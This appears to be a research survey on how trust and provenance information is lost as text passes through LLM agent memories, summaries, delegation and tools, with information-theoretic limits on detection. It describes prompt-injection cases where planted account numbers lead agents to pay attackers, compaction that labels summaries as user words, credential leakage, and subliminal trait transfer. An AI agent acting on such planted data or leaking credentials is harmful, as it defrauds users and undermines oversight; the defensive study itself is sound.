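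The writers caused nearly all of this. Their structured records contained a false permission for up to 45.4% of the requests that executors should have refused, and executors acted on those false permissions 99.0% of the time. So a structured format doesn't keep permissions accurate by itself. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment the labels were correct from the start, whereas here a model had to write and update the records.

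Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three blocks reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3%, but the timing of the rebuild matters a great deal. In one small test on purchasing tasks, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two more updates followed it. One or two confusing messages can cause most of the errors, so errors don't build up evenly with each update, and a fixed recall per hop would describe them badly.

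### A label that fades with depth

Another option is to keep the label outside the text and use a rule to determine when a new memory inherits it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) takes this approach and stores memory entries in a graph. If entry p was in the agent's context when it wrote entry c, the graph has an edge from p to c with a weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, that estimates how much p influenced c. MemLineage can set every weight to 1 or have a language model score each edge.

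Every entry also has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. The level of a new entry is

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. An untrusted label therefore passes only along edges whose weight is above τ. If none of an entry's parents clears the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. Before a risky action such as a payment, a gate checks the levels of the memories behind it and refuses if any of them is untrusted.

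Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives a chain of any length if every edge along it is above the threshold. To study what happens when the edges weaken, they used a schedule in which the weight at hop k is

w_k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

With a threshold of 0.3, the label lasts for four hops:

| Hop | Weight | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes |
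| 4 | 0.309 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.216 | No |

The entry at hop 5 then counts as trusted, so the gate would allow a payment based on it. (Ouyang and Hou tested chains of one, two, three and five hops, and the value for hop 4 follows from the formula.)

A threshold of 0.5 loses the label at hop 3, and a threshold of 0.1 loses it at hop 8. Under this schedule, the highest threshold that keeps the label roughly halves with every two hops. Any threshold above zero eventually fails. An operator who chose a threshold by testing a single hop would set it too high for longer chains.

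The schedule was scripted, with a program returning preset weights in place of scores from a language model judge. Ouyang and Hou call the pattern realistic, but each edge connects an entry to the one just before it, so it isn't obvious that a real judge would become less confident with depth. Comparing the fifth note with the fourth may be no harder than comparing the second with the first. Real scores might instead vary from hop to hop, and a single low score would lose the label, so the product rule would apply again.

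MemLineage blocked all three simulated attacks in its main test, but that test gave every edge a weight of 1, so the result doesn't show how well the judge works. With these weights, MemLineage applies conservative propagation, so an untrusted label never fades, but it also spreads widely.

### The stricter setting

Ouyang and Hou also tested three situations in which the default settings let a harmful action through: the graph had no record of the untrusted parent, the edge from that parent was too weak, or the chain was too long. A stricter setting has a separate rule for each:

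- The gate refuses risky actions based on memories with no recorded parents.
- Any recorded edge from an untrusted parent passes on the label if its weight is above zero.
- Summaries that are several hops from their source get a lower threshold.

These rules blocked the action in all three situations. The second and third rules still allowed all four harmless tasks that Ouyang and Hou considered. The first rule blocked one of them, in which a user saves an instruction to send an email and the agent later carries it out. The user's instruction has no parents because it didn't come from another memory, so the agent would need fresh confirmation or an explicit link to a trusted entry.

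Ouyang and Hou checked each situation with fixed inputs and worked out the effect on harmless tasks by analysis. The results show that the rules work as intended in these cases, but not how often they would stop a real attack or interrupt ordinary work.

### Summaries in the user's name

A label outside the text can also fail if the software attaches it to the wrong text. In a conversation with an agent, every message has a role, such as user, assistant or tool, which works as a simple origin label. When the conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary, a process called compaction.

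Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents (100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex). In every case, the software inserted the summary as a user message, so any text it included from web pages, files or tool results was labeled as coming from the user.

Some defences rely on the user's request to decide what an agent may do. Progent, for example, has a model turn the request into a policy that lists the tool calls the agent may make and limits their arguments. A separate program enforces the policy. After compaction, the latest user message may be the summary, so the policy can depend on text the user never wrote.

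Fei and colleagues tested this with a rent payment. The user gives an agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker has planted a different account number in the notice as ordinary data. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 wrote the policies. The table shows how many policies would have allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

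| Policy based on | Policy by GPT-4o | Policy by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, account planted as data | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| Summary, account planted in an instruction | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| The user's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The models marked planted instructions as suspicious in all 159 summaries that kept the account. When the account appeared as data, they marked it in only 30 of 319 summaries. Such data can look just like a legitimate record, and Fei and colleagues prove that this limits any defence that relies on the text alone.

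A policy that allows a payment doesn't always lead to one. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini made the transfer in 33 of 80 runs under the policies based on summaries. The 91% figure is for a modified version of Progent. Progent's own integrations write one policy at the start of a session, while Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request. They did this because agents completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got a new one.

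Warnings in the summaries made the policy less likely to name an attacker's account or address, but by less than a simple comparison suggests. Among summaries that kept the account or address, the policy named it 3% of the time when the summary marked it as suspicious and 65% when it didn't. But when the researchers added one warning sentence to otherwise unchanged summaries, the rate fell only from 61% to 39%. Summaries that mark an account as suspicious probably also describe it differently, for example as something the agent refused to use. Hu's tag at the end of a note also had only a partial effect.

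Leaving the attacker's account out of the summary didn't always help either. Of 410 banking policies based on such summaries, 78 still allowed the transfer, usually because they didn't limit who could receive the money. The agent could then find the account by reading the planted text again.

Fei and colleagues propose giving the policy writer only the user's own messages, while the agent still reads the summary. In October 2026, OpenAI made a related change to Guardian, the model that reviews Codex's actions, so that Guardian treats summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers altered stored summaries to include a false request from the user, the earlier version approved the attacker's payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the new version approved it in none.

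## What is lost when agents call tools and delegate to other agents?

Delegation shortens the record much as a summary does. One agent sends a brief to a second agent, which does the work and sends back a report. The web pages, files and tool results behind the report usually stay in the second agent's context, so the first agent gets conclusions without most of the evidence for them.

In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) measured 2,546 such exchanges in production coding-agent sessions. The briefs were about 2,640 characters long and the reports about 5,054. A tool result averaged 4,194 characters, so an agent that read ten of them would send back about an eighth as much text as it had read.

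### How much reaches the top agent

To estimate how much information a team of agents loses, He models the team as a tree. Agents at the bottom discover N findings, such as facts in web pages. Every agent above them reads b items, writes one summary and passes it up. The chance that any one item gets into the summary is

r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

Here C is the chance that an agent keeps an item when it has only one to read, and δ controls how quickly that chance falls as more items compete for space. The estimates are C = 0.571 and δ = 0.34. If the tree has k tiers and every agent reads the same number of items, then b = N^(1/k). The yield, or expected number of findings that reach the final answer, is

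N × r(b)^k = C^k × N^(1−δ)

Suppose there are 4,096 findings. A single agent that reads them all has about a 3.4% chance of keeping each one, so 138 get into its answer. With two tiers, 64 agents read 64 findings each and a top agent reads their 64 reports. Each agent keeps about 14% of the findings it reads, but a finding has to be kept twice, so only 79 get into the top agent's answer. The loss from crowding is the same in both cases, because (64^−0.34)² = 4096^−0.34. Two tiers keep fewer findings only because the factor C applies twice.

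Each extra tier also needs briefs, which the receiving agent may misunderstand. He estimates that agents understand 93.9% of briefs as intended, which multiplies the yield by 0.939^(k−1).

| Tiers | Items each agent reads | Findings that reach the top | Share of one-tier yield | Share after briefing losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 138 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 64 | 79 | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 16 | 45 | 32.6% | 28.7% |
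| 4 | 8 | 26 | 18.6% | 15.4% |

This is the product rule again, with a survival rate of 0.536 for each added tier. But the conclusion that extra tiers always lower the yield depends on the formula for r(b). If an agent could keep up to eight items perfectly and never more, a single agent would deliver eight findings, while four tiers of agents reading eight items each would deliver all 4,096.

The value of C comes from search results, not from reports between agents. In recorded runs of a research agent, 550 searches returned exactly one result. A result counted as kept if the agent's next turn named its web address or the distinctive words of its title, which happened 57.1% of the time. This measure counts a result as lost even if it was useless or the agent came back to it later. The formula also fits larger searches poorly, because the agent named about a third of the results whether a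 search returned five or 41.

C therefore applies to warnings such as "unverified" only by analogy. A report on Northgate Pumps is probably more likely to include the new account number than an average search result, because the task needs the number. Judging by the experiments on memory notes, the report is less likely to include a caveat about the number.

The briefing figure is uncertain too. It comes from 1,012 multi-agent runs, and annotators marked whole runs as off-target rather than individual briefs. Nearly all the information about individual briefs comes from one framework. The model also treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although the agent may still return something useful.

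### Fewer chances to corrupt the top agent

He also gives an argument in favour of delegation. The top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so an error that gets into it stays there, while a helper's context disappears when the helper finishes. If each item the top agent reads has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that it reads nothing wrong is

(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

With 4,096 findings and an error rate of 2%, this chance is practically zero for one tier, 27% for two, 72% for three and 85% for four. Weighing this benefit against the lost yield, He calculates that two or three tiers would be best for the recorded coding sessions. But only 7.8% of those sessions used a helper, and no helper delegated further.

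The formula gives a report the same chance of being wrong as a single tool result, even though the report may draw on 64 of them. That is reasonable only if most errors stay out of the report. If a helper copies Northgate's false account number into its report, discarding the helper's context doesn't remove the number from the report.

### How far a fault travels

Some faults spread all the way down a chain. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted a fault at the start of chains of three to seven stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed every stage, each time doing arithmetic on the number from the stage before. False information in the context, conflicting outputs from earlier agents, and action taken too early each corrupted every later stage, at every chain length tested. Ambiguous briefs did less damage because the model sometimes worked out what they meant. In the longest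 chains, they corrupted an average of 3.7 later stages, compared with five for each of the other three faults.

Errors from failed tool calls didn't spread, because the model did the calculation itself. But when the researchers presented the same arithmetic as a loan application, the model's success rate after a tool failure fell from 100% to 70%.

The design partly explains why the other faults spread completely, since a stage that correctly adds five to a wrong number produces another wrong number. A more informative test allowed the model to repair the chain. The model recovered in 67% of runs when it also received the correct value from before the fault, but in only 8% when it didn't, about the same as with no attempt at repair. Retrying the step didn't help because the fault was still in the input.

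### When a later stage can repair a fault

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Re-derivability is their term for how much of the information a stage needs can be reconstructed from the original problem. They built a four-stage pipeline for maths word problems and made the first stage pass on a wrong answer. They then compared runs in which the three later stages each saw only the previous stage's output with runs in which they could also see the original problem.

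| Model | No fault, problem hidden | Fault, problem hidden | Fault, problem visible | No fault, problem visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 21% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 20% | 58% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 19% | 58% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 13% | 37% | 38% |

All four models solved many more problems despite the fault when they could see the problem. For Phi-4, the improvement came entirely from repairing the fault's effects, since seeing the problem made no difference without a fault. For Qwen3-14B, seeing the problem raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and 30 points without it, so much of the 39-point gain may come from restoring details that the pipeline normally loses.

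Most of the benefit came from the first stage after the fault. When only that stage could see the problem, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 21% to 53%. When every word of the problem was replaced by a blank, accuracy stayed close to its level with the problem hidden, so extra text alone didn't help.

In the same paper, adding a second model to check reports can fail to help, or even lower accuracy, if that model can't see the problem. An inspector that couldn't see the problem changed none of the 120 results on either Qwen model. When it could see the problem, accuracy was 61 points higher on Qwen3-14B and 57 points higher on Qwen3-8B. On pipelines with no fault, the inspector that couldn't see the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama.

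Pipelines can lose a lot of accuracy even when every stage works as intended. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models in pipelines with and without access to the original problem, with no planted faults. The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points, for Gemma 3 12B. It solved 15% of a set of maths problems when each stage saw only the previous output, 55.5% when every stage could also see the problem, and 79.5% in a single call. The newer Gemma 4 12B lost 37 points.

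In a three-stage version of the pipeline, changing one instruction reduced the loss for all nine models tested on those problems. Gemma 3 12B lost 36.5 points when the first stage had to list the numerical quantities and the question, but only 7 points when the first stage also had to list every relationship stated between the quantities.

The benefit of showing the original problem again also depends on which stage sees it. In pipelines that lost information between two middle stages, showing the problem to the stage after the loss recovered 23.5 points of accuracy for Gemma 3 12B. Showing it to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, because that stage's output still had to pass through the same narrow instruction. Showing it after the loss worked better for all seven models, on both sets of problems. All these results are for maths, and the loss was smaller on the one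 other kind of task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly.

A later stage can therefore repair a fault if it comes after the point where the information was lost and has another way to reach the right answer. In the Northgate example, showing the second agent the directory page again would only repeat the false account number. If an attacker had written the page, showing it again would also give the attacker another chance to influence the result. The agent needs a record from another source, such as an old invoice from the supplier.

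### Following exact strings through tools

Tools give information further paths because an agent can read from one system and write to another. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one agent use several tool servers, such as a file system, a database and a browser. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to passwords and keys in such systems when there is no attacker. They planted fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, gave agents 147 tasks, and searched for the exact credentials in what the agents wrote later.

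The main measure covers tasks that don't require the agent to copy credentials, such as writing a status report, and excludes tasks that do, such as copying a whole project. In the covered tasks, agents still copied a credential in 11.5% of runs with GPT-5.2, 13.5% with GPT-5.4, 27.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.5% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 41.3% with MiniMax M2.7.

On these tasks, the data's route mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4 copied a credential in 67% of runs that moved content from a browser into local storage, but in only 3% of runs that turned files into documents. Li and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder to handle safely because an agent receives the whole page, while a database query can leave out the column of keys. Detailed instructions about what to remove lowered GPT-5.4's overall rate from 13.9% to 0.3%, but helped the other two models tested much less.

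Exact credentials, like NeuroTaint's canary strings, give clean measurements because a match is almost never a coincidence and no model has to judge it. However, they miss rewritten content. The search finds a complete credential or a matching core of at least ten characters, but not an encoded copy of the credential or a description of it.

To see what the search might have missed, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 read 150 of the 698 runs in which an agent had read a credential and the search had found no leak. It flagged 12 of them, or 8%. Four contained only fragments of a credential, and eight named a type of secret or its location without giving its value. The 8% isn't a miss rate, because it depends on one model's judgement and mostly concerns disclosures less serious than a copied password.

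Exact matching is mostly enough for detecting credentials, because a paraphrased password won't work. It is less suited to detecting false claims, which do just as much harm when reworded.

To work, a guard must also cover every source of sensitive text. Li and colleagues tested a guard that blocked writes containing known credentials. On the browser route, it reduced the share of DeepSeek V4 Flash runs with a leak from 79.5% to 51.3%. In an earlier, less controlled comparison, all the leaks that remained with the guard in place were on this route. Credentials also arrived there through a page-fetching tool that the guard didn't treat as a source.

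### The step at which planted instructions disappear

Random strings can also show where in a chain an injected instruction stops. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique token in each planted instruction and searched for it at every step. In the main relay test, one agent read a web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report.

| Model | Runs | Token in memory | Token in outgoing report |
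|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

Every token that got into memory also reached the outgoing report, so only the summary step removed any. Checking only the final report would have given the same rates, but it couldn't have shown whether the first or second agent had stopped the instruction.

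The results depend on where the instruction comes from. DeepSeek Chat v3 never followed an instruction that was already in its memory (0 of 24 runs), but always followed one in a tool result (8 of 8). A model's position in the chain may matter too. In a pilot with PDF files, Claude Haiku 4.5 removed the token when it wrote the summary itself, but passed it on in two of three runs when it read a summary by GPT-4o mini. Three runs are far too few to establish a difference, and all five models are at least a year old.

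As with credentials, the content may survive even when the token is missing. A model that removes instructions may also still pass on false facts. In the compaction experiments, summaries marked planted instructions as suspicious far more often than planted account numbers.

### Finding out who wrote what

Sometimes an investigator has only the final text, for instance because someone pasted it into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to recover which agent wrote each part of such a text. In their method, every agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it chooses. The shift is too small to change the meaning, but it adds up over a passage. An auditor who holds all the keys scores short stretches of text against each one and looks for the points where the best match changes.

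With four to six agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1, working from the text alone, got less than a third right. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so a large part of the advantage over the text-only models comes from having any hidden signal.

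The recovered identities also helped explain failures. When the researchers removed agents' names from logs of failed tasks, three methods for finding the agent at fault were right at most 4% of the time. Restoring the names from the hidden signals raised this to between 22% and 24%, compared with 33% to 54% with the original names.

The method requires every agent to add its signal honestly, and rewriting the text weakens that signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than five points, even though the auditor knew where each agent's part began and ended. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting would do more damage, and they don't claim to handle agents that forge or remove signals.

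Even a perfect version would identify only which agent wrote each passage, not what influenced it. The test texts had separate passages by different agents, but an agent that writes a final report usually puts everything into its own words. The whole Northgate email would carry the second agent's signal, and nothing in it would identify the directory page or the first agent that summarised it.

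## Is there a limit that no reader of the final text can beat?

Even a perfect detector can only use the information in the text it is given. If the agent would have written the same email with or without reading a page, nobody can tell from the email whether it read that page. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, expresses this idea as limits that apply to every possible reader.

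### Information can't grow along a chain

Let S be the source and T1, T2, ..., TK the texts after each hop. Suppose each hop sees only the previous text, so that T2 depends on S only through T1, and so on. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. The mutual information I(S; T) measures, in bits, how much a reader of T learns about S on average. It is zero if T and S are independent, and one bit if T settles a yes-or-no question about S whose two answers were equally likely. The data processing inequality is

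I(S; TK) ≤ ... ≤ I(S; T2) ≤ I(S; T1)

In words, no later text holds more information about the source than an earlier one. The proof splits the information in two neighbouring texts in two ways:

I(S; T1, T2) = I(S; T1) + I(S; T2 | T1) = I(S; T2) + I(S; T1 | T2)

A reader who already has T1 learns nothing more about S from T2, so I(S; T2 | T1) is zero. The term I(S; T1 | T2) can't be negative, so I(S; T2) can't be larger than I(S; T1).

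In the Northgate example, the memory note omits the words "according to the directory". The agent that writes the brief could add them back, but it would be guessing. A model's general knowledge doesn't change this unless it includes the source itself, for example because the page was in its training data.

The inequality limits only the information in a text, so a later text can still be easier for a detector to read. An English translation of a Thai summary holds no more information about the page than the Thai text does, but a detector built for English will do better on the translation. A real detector can therefore improve from one hop to the next, even though an ideal one can't.

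### The best possible guess

Suppose an agent was equally likely to have read a planted page or a neutral one, and a reader has to say which from the final email alone. Let P be the probability distribution of emails after the planted page and Q the distribution after the neutral page. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A of possible emails

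It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same email. Any reader's strategy amounts to choosing a set A of emails to call "planted". The reader is then right with probability

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A))

The best choice of A makes the last bracket equal to TV(P, Q), so the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½TV.

For example, suppose the agent orders from the rival firm in 70% of runs with the false report that Northgate has lost its safety certificate and in 20% of runs without it, and the emails are otherwise the same. TV is 0.5, so no reader can be right more than 75% of the time. A detector that flags every order to the rival catches 70% of the emails written after the report, with a false alarm rate of 20%. To catch 90%, it would also have to flag two-thirds of the orders to Northgate, raising the false alarm rate to 73%.

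A source can have a large influence even when TV is low. Suppose the agent normally chooses each firm half the time, depending on prices that the reader can't see, and a planted page reverses every choice. Each firm still gets half the orders, so TV is zero and the reader can do no better than chance, even though the page changed every order.

### When each hop must lose something

The data processing inequality allows for no loss at all. To show that a chain must lose information, we need to know how much each hop blurs its input. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey ways to measure this, called contraction coefficients. The simplest is Dobrushin's coefficient:

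η = the largest total variation distance between the hop's outputs for any two inputs

Each hop multiplies the total variation distance between two possible histories by at most η, so after K hops the distance is at most η1 × η2 × ... × ηK. If η is 0.9 at every hop, this distance is at most 0.35 after ten hops and 0.12 after twenty, which limits accuracy to 67% and 56%, respectively.

A hop that passes on a yes-or-no answer and reverses it with probability δ has η = 1 − 2δ, so η is 0.9 when the error rate is 5%. The matching coefficient for mutual information is (1 − 2δ)², which is 0.81 at the same error rate. For a label that survives a hop with probability r and appears by mistake with probability f, η is r − f, which is why the earlier calculation for false labels contains the factor (r − f)^K.

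If η equals 1, the bound doesn't imply any loss, however long the chain is. This happens when some pair of inputs always leads to different outputs. A summariser that always copies account numbers correctly has η = 1, because pages with different account numbers never produce the same summary. DeepSeek V4 Flash came close to this in Zeng's relay experiment, where it kept every fact over six hops. A model that chooses its words at random gives almost every text some tiny probability, so its η is slightly below 1. But with η = 0.9999, TV could still be 0.99 after 100 hops.

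The coefficient η depends on the difference between inputs that the hop preserves best. If a model copies every account number but drops every "unverified", η is still 1. To learn how well warnings survive, we would have to measure the distance between outputs for pairs of inputs that differ only in the warning.

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives the exact coefficient for a hop that makes the two kinds of error at different rates. The coefficient equals 1 only if the hop makes no errors or reverses every answer, which the reader can undo. Sun also proves there is no matching lower limit, so a slightly noisy hop can destroy almost all of a signal.

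Rare signals are especially easy to lose. Suppose half of all pages are planted, and a planted page leaves a telltale mark in one note in 1,000. The next hop loses 5% of marks and adds a mark to 2% of the notes that had none. Sun's formula gives a coefficient of 0.87, so up to 87% of the information could get through, but only about 1.6% does because the false marks far outnumber the real ones.

### What gets around the limit

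These limits assume that the reader has only the final text. An overseer who has kept the web page can compare its account number with the one in the email. The overseer can also replace the page with neutral content and run the agent again, which would expose even the page that reversed every order, provided the prices were the same in both runs. Bu and colleagues saw a similar effect in maths pipelines when they gave later stages the original problem, because those stages no longer depended only on the previous text.

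Intermediate logs also help. If each hop sees only the text before it, the later texts add no information about the page beyond what is in the first summary. An overseer who can store only some of the logs should therefore keep the earliest ones to learn what the source contained, although later ones show what the agents did with it.

The remaining way around the limit is to have several noisy copies, so that errors in one can be outvoted by the others.

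### When copies beat noise

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine built from unreliable parts could give reliable results. He began with a memory unit that stores one bit and has a fixed chance of error in each cycle. Like the chain of bit-flipping channels described earlier, the unit eventually becomes equally likely to be on or off. He pointed out that its contents become irrelevant rather than wrong, since they no longer depend on what went in.

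His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability e and the voting component makes an error with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

e′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If ε is one-sixth or more, repeated voting can't stop the error rate from drifting towards ½. Below one-sixth, the error rate settles at a fixed level, which is 5.9% when ε is 5%. Without voting, a bit with a 5% chance of flipping at each step has a 33% chance of being wrong after ten steps.

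To provide this protection, von Neumann's construction needs about three times as many parts for each extra step, or roughly 59,000 times as many for ten steps. His full proof for arbitrary machines also requires an error rate below 0.73%.

The vote works only if the three inputs are supposed to carry the same message and their errors are independent. Without those conditions, the error rate after a vote can be as high as ε + 3e, so errors can grow at every step. In a later design with bundles of wires, von Neumann shuffled the wires between stages, because wires that split from the same output are always wrong together. Three briefs that agents write from one faulty memory note have the same problem.

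### Counting paths

Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, found limits for any circuit of noisy parts. Their method bounds the information that an input shares with a set of outputs:

information ≤ the sum of c^(length of path) over all paths from input to output

Here c is the contraction coefficient for mutual information. Each path adds a term, which is multiplied by c for every layer the path crosses. If each part has k inputs, the number of paths can grow by a factor of k with each layer, so redundancy can make up for the loss only if ck is greater than 1. Otherwise, a circuit's answer to any question that depends on many inputs is barely better than a guess. With three inputs per part, this happens once the error rate reaches about 21%.

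The sum can count the same information twice when paths overlap. Polyanskiy and Wu give a tighter bound by imagining that each hop disappears with probability 1 − c. The share of the information that gets through is at most the probability that at least one path remains. In the version of the Northgate chain where two summaries and two notes feed one brief and one email, a single path can carry at most 43% of the information if c is 0.81 at every hop. Adding the two paths gives a bound of 86%, but the tighter bound is 58% because both paths go through the same brief and email.

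Broadcasting on a tree is a simple model of what happens when every text leads to several others. A bit starts at the root, and each node sends a copy to b new nodes. Each copy flips with probability ε, and a reader who sees only the last layer tries to guess the original bit. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000) proved in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* that if b(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1, the reader's accuracy can stay above 50% by a fixed margin at any depth. If it is less than 1, accuracy falls towards 50% as the tree gets deeper.

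| Copies made by each node | Chance that a copy flips | b(1 − 2ε)² | Better than chance at any depth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.81 | No |
| 2 | 5% | 1.62 | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | 0.72 | No |
| 3 | 20% | 1.08 | Yes |

In the third row, twenty steps produce over a million copies, but a reader who sees all of them learns almost nothing about the original bit. The copies share ancestors, so an early flip affects a large part of the tree. "Better than chance" can also mean only slightly better, especially when the product is close to 1.

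Text can carry much more than one bit. *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020) notes that the threshold is no longer exact when a message has at least five possible values. An account number can take far more than five values, so readers may be able to recover it even when the formula for a single bit suggests they can't.

Combining copies along the way takes far fewer nodes than waiting until the end. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs*, studied networks in which each node takes a majority vote of three randomly chosen nodes from the previous layer. If fewer than one in six copies flip, the original bit can be recovered even when the number of nodes per layer grows only with the logarithm of the depth. In a tree, where nodes never compare copies, that number has to grow exponentially with depth.

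### Why a team of subagents isn't redundant

Like these networks, a team of agents has many members and several layers, but in the tree of agents that He analysed, each finding starts with one agent and has a single path to the top. If 64 helpers read 64 different sets of pages, the team covers more pages, but no finding has a second copy. For each finding, the sum over paths therefore has only one term, which gets smaller with each extra layer.

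He also proves a special case. If each agent that reads b items keeps each item with probability 1/b, then every tree of agents delivers exactly one finding on average, regardless of its shape or number of agents.

To create redundancy, a system would have to give the same page to several agents and compare their reports. Using different models would help make their errors independent but wouldn't guarantee it, as the panels of model judges showed. Redundancy also protects only against noise, so if three agents each read the trade directory correctly, they will all agree on the false account number.

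### Forged records that look genuine

The final text may hold much information about what a source contained but none about who wrote it. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for this case. They consider an authoriser, a system that decides whether an agent may take a sensitive action, such as paying an account named in a record. The authoriser is text-only if the text is its only source of information about who wrote what.

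Let t be everything that the authoriser reads. Let PL be the distribution of t when a legitimate source wrote the record, and PA the distribution when an attacker did. The authoriser allows the payment with probability pL in the first case and pA in the second. Then

pL − pA ≤ TV(PL, PA)

To prove this, let g(t) be the probability that the authoriser allows the payment after reading t. Because it is text-only, g(t) is the same whoever wrote the record, so

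pL − pA = the sum of g(t) × (PL(t) − PA(t)) over all texts t

Each g(t) is between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when the authoriser allows the payment if PL(t) is greater than PA(t) and refuses it otherwise. This maximum is TV(PL, PA), so the bound holds, and an authoriser that knew both distributions could reach it.

An authoriser's refusal rates for forged and genuine records can therefore differ by at most TV, the total variation distance between the texts it sees in the two cases. If TV is 0.1 and the authoriser accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If an attacker imitates genuine records perfectly and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote them, the authoriser must accept both equally often. It can then block all forged records only by refusing all genuine ones too, which leaves suppliers unpaid.

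For example, a supplier that really had changed banks could have published the same notice as the false one about Northgate. An old invoice with a different account number wouldn't show whether the notice is genuine, since it would conflict with a real change too. Calling the supplier on a known phone number would, because the supplier's answer depends on whether the notice is genuine. Better summaries can't solve the problem, because by the data processing inequality a summary can't move the two distributions further apart.

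The theorem helps explain why models flag planted instructions more reliably than planted data. Genuine bank notices contain account numbers but not instructions to ignore the user. In one experiment, Fei and colleagues had a user ask an agent about a document's contents and then, after compaction, ask it to act on the document. The resulting policy included the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases when it appeared as data, compared with 9 of 79 when it appeared in an injected instruction. These results fit the theorem, but showing that the models had reached the limit would require an estimate of how far apart the genuine and forged records were.

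Fei and colleagues also prove a bound for summaries that omit the attacker's account. A policy of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different strings, so the chance that it includes an account number that can't be derived from its input is at most ℓ² × 2^(−h), where h measures, in bits, how unpredictable the number is. For a random 16-digit number and a policy of 2,000 characters, the chance is less than one in a billion. In their AgentDojo experiments, 918 of 1,472 summaries omitted the attacker's account or other identifier, and none of the resulting policies included it. But as earlier results showed, a policy that doesn't restrict the payee can still let the payment through.

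If the user has named the payee, proof of what the user said removes the problem. But if the user writes "pay the account in the notice", the bound applies again, because the user's words are the same whether the notice is genuine or forged. The system needs evidence of where the notice came from, such as a digital signature. Louck has proved a related result for stored memories, and also concludes that a system has to record an item's origin when the item arrives.

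### Influence without readable content

Text can also influence a model in ways that a careful reader of its meaning would not notice. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text that seems unrelated to that trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this can happen through faithful paraphrases.

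The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any mention of the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a third copy on paraphrases by a teacher model with no stated preference.

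| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase in student's preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

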